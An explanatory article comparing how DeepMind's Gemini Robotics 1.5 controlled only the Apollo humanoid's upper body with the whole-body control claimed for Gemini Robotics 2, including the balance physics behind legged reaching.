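# Whole-body humanoid control in Gemini Robotics 2, compared with upper-body control in Gemini Robotics 1.5

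## Robots run by vision-language-action models, and the Gemini Robotics releases

Gemini Robotics is Google DeepMind's family of AI models for controlling robots. Its central model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings, and outputs movement commands. The same kind of network can control different machines, from a pair of arms at a table to a humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person. DeepMind's models moved only the upper half of a humanoid until Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, which also moves the legs.

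Most robots at work today either follow a program written for one repetitive job or depend on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Teleoperation is also a common way to record training examples for a VLA. A person steers the arms through a task many times, the recordings pair the camera images with the arm movements, and the network learns to produce movements that fit the images. ALOHA 2, the two-armed robot that supplied most of the data for the first Gemini Robotics model, was built for teleoperation.

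### One control cycle

When a robot arm is told to pick up a cup, the cycle starts with one or more camera images, the text of the instruction, and the current positions of the arm's joints. Designs differ in how they handle the joint positions. *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), which describes a system for robot arms in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), pairs each camera image with the robot's pose at the same instant. The model card in DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists only text and images as inputs, though it includes robot sensor data in the training material, so it is unclear whether that model receives joint positions while it runs, and in what form.

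The network then turns the snapshot into movement commands. In the type of VLA that *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) examines, a large vision-language component, the backbone, processes the images and text once. A second component, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into an action chunk, a short sequence of future movement commands that the VLA outputs at once. A single command can be just seven numbers, as in *ChunkVLA-AM*: three for how far to shift the gripper, three for how far to turn it, and one for whether it is open or closed.

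VLAs output motor targets in chunks because the network can't compute them one at a time as fast as the motors need them. One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to the review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), while the joint motors need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. A chunk covers between half a second and two seconds, so the robot can work through one chunk while the network computes the next.

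The low-level controller is fast software that turns the VLA's commands into joint movements and, on a robot with legs, keeps it upright. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the VLA for a small industrial arm produced 25 commands a second and the arm's own controller ran at 125, so software divided each 40-millisecond command into five evenly spaced steps. This layer can also check and adjust commands, as in *ChunkVLA-AM*, where a computer beside the robot smooths, clips and checks them before the arm executes them.

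Then the cycle repeats with a fresh snapshot. The simplest arrangement is to finish the chunk, stop, and wait for another, and *vla.cpp* (2026) contains measurements of what the waiting costs. An arm with the task of moving a cup into a basket executed 25 commands at 20 a second, which takes 1.25 seconds, and then stood still until the next chunk arrived. If S is the number of commands, Δt the time between them and L the wait, the arm's real pace in commands per second is approximately

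S / (L + S × Δt).

The wait rose from 0.11 seconds with the fastest of four computing set-ups to 3.65 seconds with the slowest, and the arm's average rate fell from 17.7 commands a second to 5.0.

DeepMind split its first model in two to deal with delay, according to its technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025). The backbone ran in a data centre and responded in under 160 milliseconds, while a smaller decoder ran on the robot's own computer. Going from camera image to action chunk, a batch of commands, took about 250 milliseconds, yet the robot still received 50 commands a second. At that rate the robot uses 12 or 13 commands in 250 milliseconds, so if the system computes one chunk at a time, each chunk needs at least 13 commands to last until the next is ready. DeepMind's announcement of version 2 has no comparable figures.

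The drawback of chunks is that new images can't affect a chunk once it is running. If somebody nudges the cup half a second in, the arm keeps moving towards the cup's old position, and the low-level controller holds the commanded positions even if they no longer make sense. The arm can also jerk between chunks, because the network computes each chunk from a slightly outdated image, so the start of one may not match the end of the last. One remedy, real-time chunking, freezes the commands that the robot will carry out while the next chunk is being computed and generates the rest to follow on from them. If the new chunk is still late, the controller in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* pauses the robot. This is usually safe for an arm fixed to a table, but probably not for a humanoid halfway through a step, unless something other than the VLA keeps it balanced.

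### Robot bodies and how testers score them

Roboticists call a particular robot body, with its own shape, joints, hands and sensors, an embodiment. A rough measure of its complexity is its number of degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move. A gripper that only opens and closes has one degree of freedom. Each degree of freedom usually corresponds to one joint, so The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a hand with 22 degrees of freedom as a 22-joint hand.

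It is hard for one model to control several kinds of robot, because the seven numbers that move a gripper cannot control a hand with 22 joints. DeepMind's first VLA for use without a network connection needed a separate checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) for each kind of robot. Version 1.5 used a single checkpoint to run the ALOHA robot, a pair of Franka arms, and a humanoid. Version 2 apparently continues this. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that one checkpoint ran a humanoid with two different makes of hand, as well as a two-armed Franka robot with a gripper.

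Testers measure results in two ways. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, while the progress score gives partial credit for the part it completes. When DeepMind tested a robot on hanging a blue hat on a hook, it scored 0.5 for grasping the hat, 0.75 for trying to hang it and 1.0 if the hat ended up on the hook. A robot that grasped the hat every time but got no further would average 0.5 on progress with a success rate of zero. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* mostly reports progress scores, with success rates largely in an appendix, so a reader who mistakes the scores in its main charts for success rates will overestimate how reliable the robots were.

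### The planner and the models that move the robot

A VLA works best on short instructions. For longer tasks, DeepMind pairs it with an embodied reasoning (ER) model, a vision-language model that plans the task, talks to people and sends the VLA its next instruction.

DeepMind's example in the 1.5 report is the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". With the user's permission, the ER model looks up the travel itinerary and a weather forecast and works out which clothes are suitable. It then sends the VLA an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks this into movements of a few seconds each, starting with picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and produces the motor commands. Meanwhile, the ER model checks the camera images and sends the next instruction only once the step has succeeded. The ER model moves the robot only by calling the VLA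 as a tool, much as it calls a web search.

The third member of the family, Gemini Robotics On-Device, is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own hardware, for places where a network connection is slow or missing. It does the larger VLA's work, such as fetching and folding the jacket, but not the planner's. DeepMind claims control of full humanoids for the larger VLA, while for the On-Device model it highlights how quickly developers can adapt it to new two-armed robots.

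### The releases and who can use them

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the first Gemini Robotics on 12 March 2025. The company trained the model mainly on data from ALOHA 2 and said developers could specialise it for more complex bodies, such as a humanoid. These specialised versions could do little beyond variations of the tasks they were trained on.

Version 1.5 followed on 25 September 2025. Its VLA can write out its reasoning in words before the robot moves, and an ER model directs the VLA. Developers could use the ER model immediately, but only selected partners could use the VLA, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* by Carolina Parada (2025), DeepMind's head of robotics.

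Gemini Robotics 2 came out on 30 July 2026 as a set of three models, again with different terms of access. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is open to developers through Google AI Studio, Google's website for building with its models, and is in private preview on the company's platform for business customers. The main VLA and On-Device 2 are available only to early-access partners, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Others can join a waitlist through a form on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* page. Outside developers therefore need DeepMind's consent to independently test the model that moves the legs.

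The newest version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, is a VLA that DeepMind describes as its most capable so far. DeepMind announced it on 10 November 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), though some press accounts, including Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), give the date as 12 November. It is open to Google's robotics partners, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) the day after the announcement.

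### Apollo, and the step from upper body to whole body

The humanoid in all four releases is Apollo, made by the American company Apptronik, though possibly not the same generation throughout. DeepMind called it only "Apollo" in its announcements of March and September 2025 and in its 1.5 report, but specified Apollo 2 in the announcement of version 2. Accounts of version 2.5 also name Apollo 2. The 2025 robot was presumably the earlier generation. Any improvement from version 1.5 to version 2 could therefore be partly due to better hardware, such as the five-fingered SharpaWave hands with 22 degrees of freedom that Apollo 2 used in DeepMind's demonstrations.

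DeepMind attributes the change to the model. In the July announcement, Parada writes that "our previous models controlled the humanoid's upper-body to achieve table-top tasks", and that the new one can control "entire humanoid robots". Upper-body control here covers the arms and hands, and any head and waist motion that accompanies them, but not the legs. Whole-body control means controlling the legs, torso, arms and hands together, so that the robot can balance, step and reach as part of one task. In DeepMind's main example, a person asks Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. A robot with only upper-body control could at most have picked up the can, and only if someone had first placed the robot at the table.

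However, "control" here could mean that the VLA computes the movement of every leg joint, or that it sends a brief step command to a low-level controller, which then computes the joint movements. The July announcement is compatible with either.

Google DeepMind makes the same claim for version 2.5, in slightly more detail. On its current product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company writes that the model dynamically balances the robot's centre of gravity so that the robot can step, squat and bend in cluttered spaces instead of reaching from a fixed position. The factory trial that accompanied the release was narrower. Gasgoo reports that on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, an ER model handled the workflow while version 2.5 controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2, which sorted loose metal brackets into containers.

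## What Gemini Robotics 1.5 controlled: the upper body

In July 2026, ten months after releasing version 1.5, DeepMind gave its clearest statement of which parts of Apollo its earlier models moved. The September 2025 technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, does not list the joints the model controlled. Its model card describes the output only as "continuous numerical values that represent robot actions", which could apply to a pair of arms or an entire humanoid. Readers have to infer which parts the model controlled from examples, mainly a series of captioned pictures of Apollo packing a bag.

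### Which parts of Apollo moved

The model generated the captions as text during the task. Each gives the next step and then describes a movement, such as "left arm moves forward". The captions cover the arms, wrists, hands, gaze ("looks slightly up") and torso ("body turns slightly right"). The robot presumably moves its gaze with a neck joint and turns its body with a waist joint, although DeepMind names neither. Upper-body control in version 1.5 therefore seems to have extended somewhat beyond the arms and hands. Neither the captions nor the rest of the report mentions legs, walking, crouching or how the robot stood.

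The captions are imperfect evidence because the model generates its motor commands separately and could move joints that the text leaves out. DeepMind also shortened several captions with ellipses.

The boundary between upper and lower body also matters. *The NAO humanoid* (2008), a paper on the design of a small humanoid, counts 14 of the robot's 25 degrees of freedom as upper body (trunk, arms and head) and 11 as lower body (legs and pelvis). NAO bends forward using joints in the pelvis, so on a robot built like this, leaning over a table is a lower-body movement even if the feet stay in place. The Apollo captions describe turns of the body but no bends, so they give no sign that Gemini Robotics 1.5 used the hips.

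In the report's appendix, DeepMind says a humanoid is much harder to control than the two-armed robots because of its many-fingered hands, its "higher degree-of-freedom whole-body control", and its limited view of its workspace, which forces it to move in order to see. Read literally, the phrase about whole-body control contradicts Parada, who wrote in July 2026 that version 2 could control entire humanoids "for the first time". The 2025 phrase was probably loose and meant the coordination of head, torso, arms and hands. DeepMind does have an interest in making its new release look new, but it never instructed Apollo to go anywhere in the 2025 tasks, which supports Parada's statement.

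DeepMind has not disclosed what Apollo's legs did while the model controlled the upper body. Apollo may have stood on powered legs while a separate low-level controller kept it balanced, or a stand may have held it up. DeepMind's first technical report, *Gemini Robotics*, places stable mobility in the lowest levels of a robot's control software, beneath the VLA. That would fit a separate balance controller, but the passage is about robots in general, not Apollo.

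Two details in the 1.5 report are only weak evidence that Apollo crouched. First, Apollo handled objects on surfaces at heights absent from its training data, but DeepMind doesn't give the heights, and arms alone can cope with modest differences. Second, the test tasks include putting a bottle on the bottom shelf of a wardrobe. DeepMind used the same task for ALOHA, whose arms work at a table, so a robot that could not lower itself could probably reach the shelf.

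### Reasoning in words before moving

The captions exist because version 1.5 has a mode, which DeepMind calls thinking, in which the VLA generates a short piece of text before it generates movement. The model then produces motor values from that text together with the images and the instruction. Without thinking, it produces them from the images and the instruction alone.

According to DeepMind, this helps because it splits a hard translation into two easier ones. The model first turns an instruction such as "sort the clothes" into a description of a movement, such as "move the gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes." This step uses the language and vision abilities that the model inherits from Gemini. The model then turns that description into motor values, which is a simpler mapping and the only part it has to learn from the robot data.

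The model can reason in text at several levels. In Parada's laundry example in the launch announcement, it first works out that sorting by colour means putting white clothes in the white bin and everything else in the black one. It then picks a step, such as putting the red sweater in the black bin. It also works out the detailed motion within that step, such as pulling a sweater closer to make it easier to pick up.

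The bag-packing example on Apollo runs as follows:

1. The text gives the next step as picking up the yellow tennis ball from the table with the left hand, and the left arm moves forward.
2. The step stays the same while the hand closes. The description is now that the left arm moves backward and up, the left wrist rotates and the left hand "power grasps", meaning that the fingers wrap around the ball instead of pinching it.
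3. With the ball in the hand, the next step changes to putting it in the white bag. The left arm shifts slightly and the hand opens.
4. The next target is a purple water bottle, which the robot is to pick up with its right hand.
5. The bottle slips and lands near the left hand. The next piece of text gives the step as picking up the bottle with the left hand, and the left arm reaches for it.

The change at step 3 happens without a separate program to check whether the grasp succeeded. The change at step 5 is more interesting because the model switched arms instead of repeating the failed movement, a sensible choice given where the bottle had landed. Both changes also help people nearby, who can read what the robot is about to do. However, this is one run that DeepMind chose to publish, so we can tell from it that such a recovery is possible, but not how often it happens.

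DeepMind compared the same model with thinking on and off on multi-step tasks. The model had higher progress scores with thinking on, a gain DeepMind calls "sizable" but shows only in a chart.

The VLA's own reasoning has limits. DeepMind also tried eight longer tasks, some of which required a web search or remembering how a desk had been arranged. The VLA alone reached progress scores of up to 44%, but it often came close to 80% when the ER model planned for it. DeepMind attributes the difference to the VLA being the smaller model and optimised mainly for movement. These tests used only ALOHA and the two-armed Franka robot, not Apollo, and DeepMind gave the model extra training on the Franka beforehand.

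### One model trained on three robots

Version 1.5 also introduced a new training mechanism. Robot data are expensive because people have to record most of the data by teleoperation, and a recording made with ALOHA's simple grippers can't be directly applied to Apollo's five-fingered hands.

DeepMind trained version 1.5 on combined recordings of thousands of tasks from ALOHA, the Franka and Apollo, along with text, images and video from the internet. It calls the training recipe Motion Transfer and pairs it with a new model architecture. DeepMind wanted the model to learn what movements on different robots have in common, so that a skill recorded on one robot could be used on the others.

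DeepMind has disclosed little about how Motion Transfer works. It says the technique works by "aligning the different embodiments and extracting commonalities", which describes the goal better than the method. The report has no diagram of the new architecture and no formula for what the training optimises. It describes the amount of data for each robot only as large for ALOHA, moderate for the Franka and scarce for the humanoid.

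The omission matters because there are several known ways to do this, and they would have different consequences for a humanoid. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes three:

- The VLA outputs where the hand or gripper should go, and software for each robot calculates the joint angles that put it there.
- The VLA has a separate output component, or decoder, for each robot.
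- The VLA receives a description of the robot's joints as an input and adapts its commands to them.

If DeepMind used hand positions, ALOHA's recordings would be fairly easy to reuse for Apollo's arms, but they would contain nothing about how to place five fingers or when to turn the waist. Separate decoders could handle the fingers, but each would need enough data from its own robot. Version 1.5 runs all three robots from one checkpoint, but it could still use separate decoders because one checkpoint can contain several.

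The one hint about how Motion Transfer works is DeepMind's statement that the changes to the architecture already equip the model to learn from videos that have no recorded motor commands. This suggests that the model represents movement in a way that doesn't depend on any particular robot's joints. *WLA³* (2026) describes a system of roughly this kind, in which different sources of data share a common description of motion while each robot keeps its own commands. Whether Motion Transfer resembles it is a guess. In its survey of related systems, a year after the release, *WLA³* specifies the shared coordinates that one competitor uses and the hand-relative commands of another, but for Motion Transfer it reports only that skills transfer between robots.

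### How DeepMind tested the model on Apollo

The benchmark for version 1.5 has 230 tasks across the three robots. For every comparison in the report, DeepMind tested the competing models on real robots at the same workstation, alternating between them. This made it less likely that a change in the lighting or a loose finger joint would be mistaken for a difference between the models.

Over 90% of the evaluation episodes during development ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with scenes that DeepMind had matched to the real ones. DeepMind found that pairs of models ranked in the same order in simulation as on real robots, which makes the simulator useful for choosing between two versions of a model. Success rates in simulation may differ from those on real robots, and DeepMind accepts that real trials are still necessary to establish a model's quality.

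The tests cover four kinds of generalisation, meaning the ability to cope with conditions that differ from the training data. For Apollo, many of them are variations on putting a small object into a white bag:

- *Visual*: the background, the lighting or the surrounding objects change.
- *Instruction*: the request comes with spelling mistakes ("Pikc up the stress ball"), in different words or in Spanish.
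- *Action*: the robot has to adapt its movements, for instance to a black flashlight or a purple die instead of the usual objects.
- *Task*: the whole job is new, such as hanging a hat on a hook or wiping the top of a toaster.

DeepMind wrote 24 tasks for Apollo to cover the first three kinds and ordinary performance, and reused ALOHA's 12 tasks for the last kind. Another 7 tasks test whether skills recorded on ALOHA carry over to Apollo, and 14 have several steps, such as packing five gifts or sorting snacks into bins by colour. The hardest reach among the 24 is probably for a can of Pringles on the top shelf of a rack.

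Gemini Robotics 1.5 did better on Apollo than Gemini Robotics On-Device in all four kinds of generalisation. DeepMind warns that the comparison is uneven because the On-Device model came out earlier and had less training data. The result shows progress between releases, but not how much of it came from the new architecture.

The Gemini Robotics 1.5 report shows Apollo's scores only as bars in charts, with no printed numbers in the main text or the appendix. Its printed failure rates come from the eight longer tasks on the other two robots. In those tasks, 22% of sub-tasks failed when the ER model did the planning, and in 9% the cause was the VLA's failure to carry out the movement. The March 2025 report gives an average success rate of 63% for the adapted Franka robot, but for Apollo it gives only the general finding that the adapted models did about as well as, or slightly better than, a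 specialised competitor on familiar tasks. There is therefore no printed baseline for measuring how much version 2 improved on Apollo's earlier table-top work.

Reading values off the main charts would help only a little, because they show progress scores and some of the Apollo tasks give a lot of partial credit. In a task that involves picking up a particular piece of lettuce with the right hand, the robot scores 0.75 for touching the correct piece and 0.5 for picking up the wrong one. In the bag-packing tasks, it scores 0.5 for putting the wrong object in the bag. The success-rate charts in the appendix are a better guide to whether Apollo would be useful.

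### Why data from other robots helped Apollo most

To find out where the improvement came from, DeepMind trained three variants of the model: one on a single robot's data, one on all three robots' data without Motion Transfer, and one on all three robots' data with it. Adding the other robots' data generally improved generalisation, and Motion Transfer improved it further.

A stricter test used tasks for which the robot being tested had no training data. For Apollo, these were the seven tasks from ALOHA's data. The robot had to put a green shirt in a wicker basket, push a door to the right, close a drawer by its red knob, stack a tray on a set of drawers, put a blue block in one drawer and a green block in another, and wipe a toy pear with a towel. DeepMind singles out opening a wardrobe as a motor skill completely outside Apollo's own data. The scoring is again fairly lenient, since moving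 the door or the drawer halfway earns full marks. Still, DeepMind reports success rates alongside the progress scores here to show that the robots finished some of these tasks.

Models trained on one robot's data did poorly on this test. What helped instead depended on the robot:

| Robot | Its own data | Effect of adding other robots' data | Further effect of Motion Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Large | Small | Clear gain |
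| Two-armed Franka | Moderate | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| Apollo | Scarce | Largest gain of the three | Less pronounced |

Apollo's large gain is expected, since a robot with few recordings of its own has the most to learn from others. The weaker effect of Motion Transfer is more surprising, because the humanoid most needed help. DeepMind suggests that the technique may align bodies less well when they differ too much. ALOHA and the Franka are both pairs of arms with grippers, while Apollo has hands, a head and a torso that turns.

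This is plausible, and work on a related problem offers some support. *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (2026) describes an attempt to teach robots from recordings of people. The researchers measured the distance between the model's internal representations of human and robot movements, then trained the model to reduce it. The distance fell from 3.81 to 1.53 on their scale, and the skill-transfer score rose from 49.7 to 62.7. So how differently the model represents two bodies seems to affect how much skill transfers between them.

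DeepMind's experiment can't establish that Motion Transfer did less for Apollo because Apollo's body is unusual. The experiment covered only three robots, and Apollo had both the most unusual body and the least data. Motion Transfer may have done less for Apollo because there were too few Apollo recordings to align with anything. One way to separate the two explanations would be to repeat the training with most of ALOHA's data removed. If Motion Transfer then did less for ALOHA as well, scarce data would be at least part of the explanation.

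DeepMind announced that tasks from ALOHA's training "also just work" on Apollo and the Franka, meaning that they succeed without extra training. SiliconANGLE (2025) overstated this by reporting that the two robots could perform the tasks "just as well", since DeepMind did not claim that they succeed equally often.

ALOHA and the Franka have no legs, so Apollo could learn a good deal from their data about handling drawers and towels, but nothing about taking a step. Whatever Motion Transfer contributed to version 2, the examples of leg movement must have come from another source.

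### What a humanoid can do without moving its feet

When a robot has only upper-body control and a fixed stance, its feet stay where someone put them and its hips stay at one height. If it fails a chore but would succeed once a person moved it to the right spot and put everything within reach, it failed only because it couldn't step or crouch. If it would still fail, something other than its legs is at least part of the problem.

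| Chore | With a fixed stance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pack gifts from a table into a bag | Possible | Nothing |
| Sort a pile of clothes into two boxes on a table | Possible | Nothing |
| Wipe a long dining table | Only the part within reach | Steps along the table |
| Pick up a sock from the floor | Not possible | A crouch or a deep bend |
| Move a watering can from a table to a shelf across the room | Only the first half | Steps, and a crouch if the shelf is low |
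| Tie a knot in a piece of string | Possible in principle | Finger skill |

For the first two chores, which come from DeepMind's own tests of version 1.5 on Apollo, "possible" means only that DeepMind tried them, not that the robot could do them reliably. The sock on the floor is the clearest example of a failure due to stance, because Apollo packed white socks into a bag in the same tests, and the main difference is that this sock is about a metre lower.

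The watering-can task from the launch of version 2 can be divided in a similar way. Version 1.5 had repeatedly controlled Apollo as it picked up objects and put them in containers. If a person had wheeled the robot from the table to the shelf with the can in its hand, version 1.5 might well have managed the rest, provided the shelf was high enough.

A robot can tie a knot without moving its feet. DeepMind presents knot-tying in Gemini Robotics 2 as an advance in dexterity, made with a new hand. In 2025 it acknowledged that version 1.5 was no more dexterous than its predecessor. Giving version 1.5 control of the legs would have let the robot walk to the string, but would not have made it more dexterous.

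The test makes the fixed stance look slightly better than it is, because it bases reach only on arm length. When a standing robot holds out a full watering can, its weight shifts, and how far it can safely reach depends on how its legs respond.

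## What control of the whole body requires

A person reaching down to a low shelf bends the knees and moves the hips back while the arm goes forward. Whole-body control of a humanoid is this kind of coordination. The legs and torso move to suit where the hands need to go, and the hands go only where the robot can reach without falling. A robot that can walk and use its hands doesn't have whole-body control unless it coordinates them in this way.

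### What counts as whole-body control

Walking alone doesn't count as whole-body control. Early humanoid controllers based on reinforcement learning (trial and error, here in simulation) learned to keep a robot balanced, follow a commanded speed and cope with uneven ground, according to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HuGE*. Such a controller can move a robot across a room, but it has no goal for the hands.

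Whole-body control requires a robot to coordinate its legs and arms, not just walk and manipulate in turn. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how early work on humanoids kept the two tasks separate. Most walking studies kept the upper body upright, which reduced the problem to controlling the legs, and most table-top studies kept the legs still. A robot could fetch a cup by switching between two such programs, without using its legs to help its arms.

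A pair of arms on a wheeled base comes closer to whole-body control, because software can plan the movements of the base and the arms together. *Hold My Beer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a good deal of earlier work that does this. A wheeled robot doesn't pose the same balance problem as a legged one, though, because its wheels stay on the floor and a wide, heavy base normally keeps it upright whatever the arms do.

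A humanoid that balances while it works at a table is harder to classify, because its legs are active. *Balancing and Walking Using Full Dynamics LQR Control With Contact Constraints* (2017) reports that a robot kept its balance while a 10 kg mass on its torso swung by about 6 degrees, at up to 0.8 swings a second forwards and backwards and 0.5 from side to side. The legs only resisted this disturbance and did not help a hand reach anything, so this is upper-body control with a separate balance controller underneath. It would become whole-body control if the legs pushed the hips back so that the torso could lean further over the table. Gemini Robotics 1.5 could therefore have run on an Apollo that balanced on powered legs and still have been an upper-body system.

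The other hard case is a robot that walks to a shelf, stops and only then reaches. If its legs bend to lower the hand, the reach itself is whole-body control. If its legs lock when it stops, it has walked and then manipulated. It may still have chosen where to stand with the reach in mind, but I would count that as only a weak form of whole-body control, because a programmer could get much the same result with a fixed stopping distance.

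DeepMind's watering-can demonstration is close to this boundary, because a robot that walked and reached in turn could produce the same order of events. The destination, a bin on the bottom shelf, is better evidence of whole-body control, because the robot probably couldn't reach it without bending its legs or hips.

Engineers also use "whole-body control" in a narrower sense, for software that calculates the joint torques a robot needs at that moment to meet several goals at once. Gu and colleagues explain that when goals conflict, the software can rank them strictly, so that balance takes priority over reaching, or give each goal a weight. Weighting is quicker to compute but lets a minor goal interfere with an important one. DeepMind uses the phrase more broadly, to describe what the robot can do.

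### Balance when the robot stands still

Unlike a humanoid, a factory arm is bolted to the floor, which holds it in place however far it reaches. *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots*, a chapter in the *Springer Handbook of Robotics*, explains that describing a legged robot's posture takes one number for each joint, plus three for its position in the room and three for its body's orientation. The motors move the joints but can't directly change the last six numbers. To control those, the robot has to push against something, usually the ground.

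A humanoid's feet can also press down on the floor but can't pull up on it, and friction limits how hard they can push sideways. Stronger motors wouldn't remove these limits. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) compares feet to spacecraft thrusters that work only in certain places and have to be off whenever they move.

To stand still on a flat floor, a robot must keep its centre of mass, the average position of its parts weighted by mass, directly above its support area. The support area is the region inside an imaginary rubber band stretched around every point where the feet touch the floor, so it includes the floor between the feet.

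The floor's upward push has to balance the robot's weight. This push acts at a point called the centre of pressure, which the robot can shift by pressing harder with its toes or heels, but only within the support area. If the centre of mass is ahead of the toes, the push acts too far back to hold the robot up, and the feet begin to rotate about their front edge. Humanoids have less room for error than four-legged robots because they have a smaller support area and a higher centre of mass.

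### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe Apollo. A robot weighs 70 kg, with 35 kg in its upper half and 35 kg in its lower half. Its feet are side by side, its toes reach 12 cm ahead of its ankles, and it holds a 2 kg object 70 cm ahead of them. If U and L are the distances of the upper and lower halves' centres of mass ahead of the ankles, in centimetres, the combined centre of mass is at

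(35 × U + 35 × L + 2 × 70) / 72.

The robot can stand still only if the answer is no more than 12.

| Posture | Upper half | Lower half | Combined centre of mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, with the object | 5 cm | 5 cm | 6.8 cm | Stands |
| Leaning, with the object | 30 cm | 5 cm | 19.0 cm | Tips |
| Leaning, empty-handed | 30 cm | 5 cm | 17.5 cm | Tips |
| Leaning, with the object and hips back | 30 cm | 9.3 cm behind the ankles | 12.0 cm | About to tip |

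The robot would tip even with empty hands, because its torso, head and arms, which together weigh 35 kg, have to move forward with the hand. The object's weight moves the leaning robot's centre of mass by only 1.5 cm.

To stay up without stepping, the robot must move its lower half back by just over 14 cm. That leaves it balanced on the edge of its toes, and each extra centimetre of safety margin requires moving the hips back about 2 cm more. Moving the hips back also moves the shoulders back, so the robot has to bend further or stretch its arm to keep its hand in the same place. A program that planned the arm movement first and adjusted the legs afterwards could easily produce a reach that the legs can't support.

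With a heavier load of 10 kg at the same distance, the combined centre of mass would be 13.1 cm ahead of the ankles even with the robot upright, so the robot would tip before it leaned at all. According to Gu and colleagues, a controller can treat a light, slow-moving object as an outside force, but when the object is heavy or moves quickly, the controller has to balance the robot and the object as a single body.

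The robot can instead take a step. If it puts one foot 20 cm forward, the toes of that foot are 32 cm ahead of the original ankle position. Moving the leg also shifts the centre of mass forward by a few centimetres, but the centre of mass ends up well inside the enlarged support area.

### How stepping relaxes the condition

According to lecture slides from the University of Bonn, a walking robot's centre of mass can leave the support area during a step, but its centre of pressure must stay within the footprint of the supporting foot. The robot falls forward for part of each step, and the next foot lands in time to catch it.

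Until the end of the 1970s, according to *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots*, every legged robot moved slowly enough to keep its centre of mass above its feet. Apollo 2 is apparently slow too, since Parada acknowledges that DeepMind's robots "have more to advance in movement speed". It could be walking in this older way, but a robot can be slow for many other reasons.

Once the robot is moving, its speed matters as well as its position. The handbook chapter gives a formula for the capture point, the place towards which the centre of mass is heading:

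capture point = position + speed / ω, where ω = √(g / h).

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. If the capture point is above the support area, the robot can come to a stop without a step. If it isn't, the robot needs to put a foot there or do something else to recover. (The formula assumes that the centre of mass stays at one height and that the robot doesn't swing its body or arms.)

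For a centre of mass 1 metre up, ω is about 3.1 per second. Suppose the robot in the worked example is upright with its 2 kg object and drifting forward at 0.3 metres a second, a slow walking speed. Its centre of mass is only 7 cm ahead of the ankles, which would be safe if the robot were still. But its capture point is about 16 cm ahead, beyond the toes, so it has to step.

*Walking on Partial Footholds Including Line Contacts with the Humanoid Robot Atlas* (2016) lists ways besides stepping that people recover their balance and humanoids can copy: shifting the pressure under the foot, lunging with the upper body, and moving the arms. The last two are awkward for a robot at work because its arms may be holding something, such as a full watering can.

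*Hierarchical Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control for Robust Locomotion on Humanoid Robots* (2025) gives some idea of how much this help matters. When the researchers twisted a walking robot's torso, the robot limited its pelvis rotation better if it could use its torso and arms. Without them, it relied more on friction under the supporting foot. In a separate test, they applied forces of up to 600 newtons for a tenth of a second to a robot stepping in place. Letting it adjust the timing of its steps raised the number of recoveries by 36%. A robot whose arms are busy probably has to depend more on adjustments like this.

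### Why walking disturbs the hands

Even a robot that can walk without falling has trouble keeping its hands steady as it walks. Li and colleagues measured the hand acceleration of a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, as it stepped in place under the manufacturer's controller. The average was about 5 metres per second squared, half the acceleration of a falling object and more than ten times the human level.

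Jang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SEEC*, trace the disturbance to the short jolt from each footfall and the sway of the body as its weight moves from one foot to the other. Both reach the hand through the base, the part of the body to which the arms connect. When the base accelerates in a straight line, the hand does too. When the base rotates, the hand undergoes further accelerations, some of which grow with its distance from the base.

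An error too small to notice at the feet could make the robot's hand miss a handle. If the whole robot tilts by 1 degree about its ankles and its hand is 1.3 metres from them, the hand moves by 2.3 cm.

Walking also moves the cameras. *Language-Forcing* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change of viewpoint can alter much of the image, while a hand's first contact with an object may change very little of it. A model that learns to predict future images may therefore give too much weight to changes in viewpoint and too little to contact. The researchers trained such a model with added descriptions of how far the task had progressed, and its average success rate on five real tasks rose from 53% to 71%. The experiment didn't isolate camera movement, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from handling it better.

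When a robot walks towards a shelf, the shelf's position relative to the robot changes with every step. The robot must either keep updating that position or store the shelf's position relative to the room and know exactly where it is in the room. Delay makes this harder, because the robot keeps moving while the model processes an image. At 0.3 metres a second, a robot travels 7.5 cm in the 250 milliseconds that the first Gemini Robotics model needed to turn an image into commands.

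The arms can cancel out some of the shaking. In one demonstration by Jang and colleagues, a walking robot carried snacks with their controller running the left arm and a conventional method running the right. The left arm kept its snacks on the plate, but the right arm dropped its snacks. The controller held the hand steady only relative to the robot's body. The researchers left holding it steady relative to the room for future work, because that requires an accurate, continuously updated estimate of the robot's position. Carrying a plate is therefore easier than placing it on a shelf while walking.

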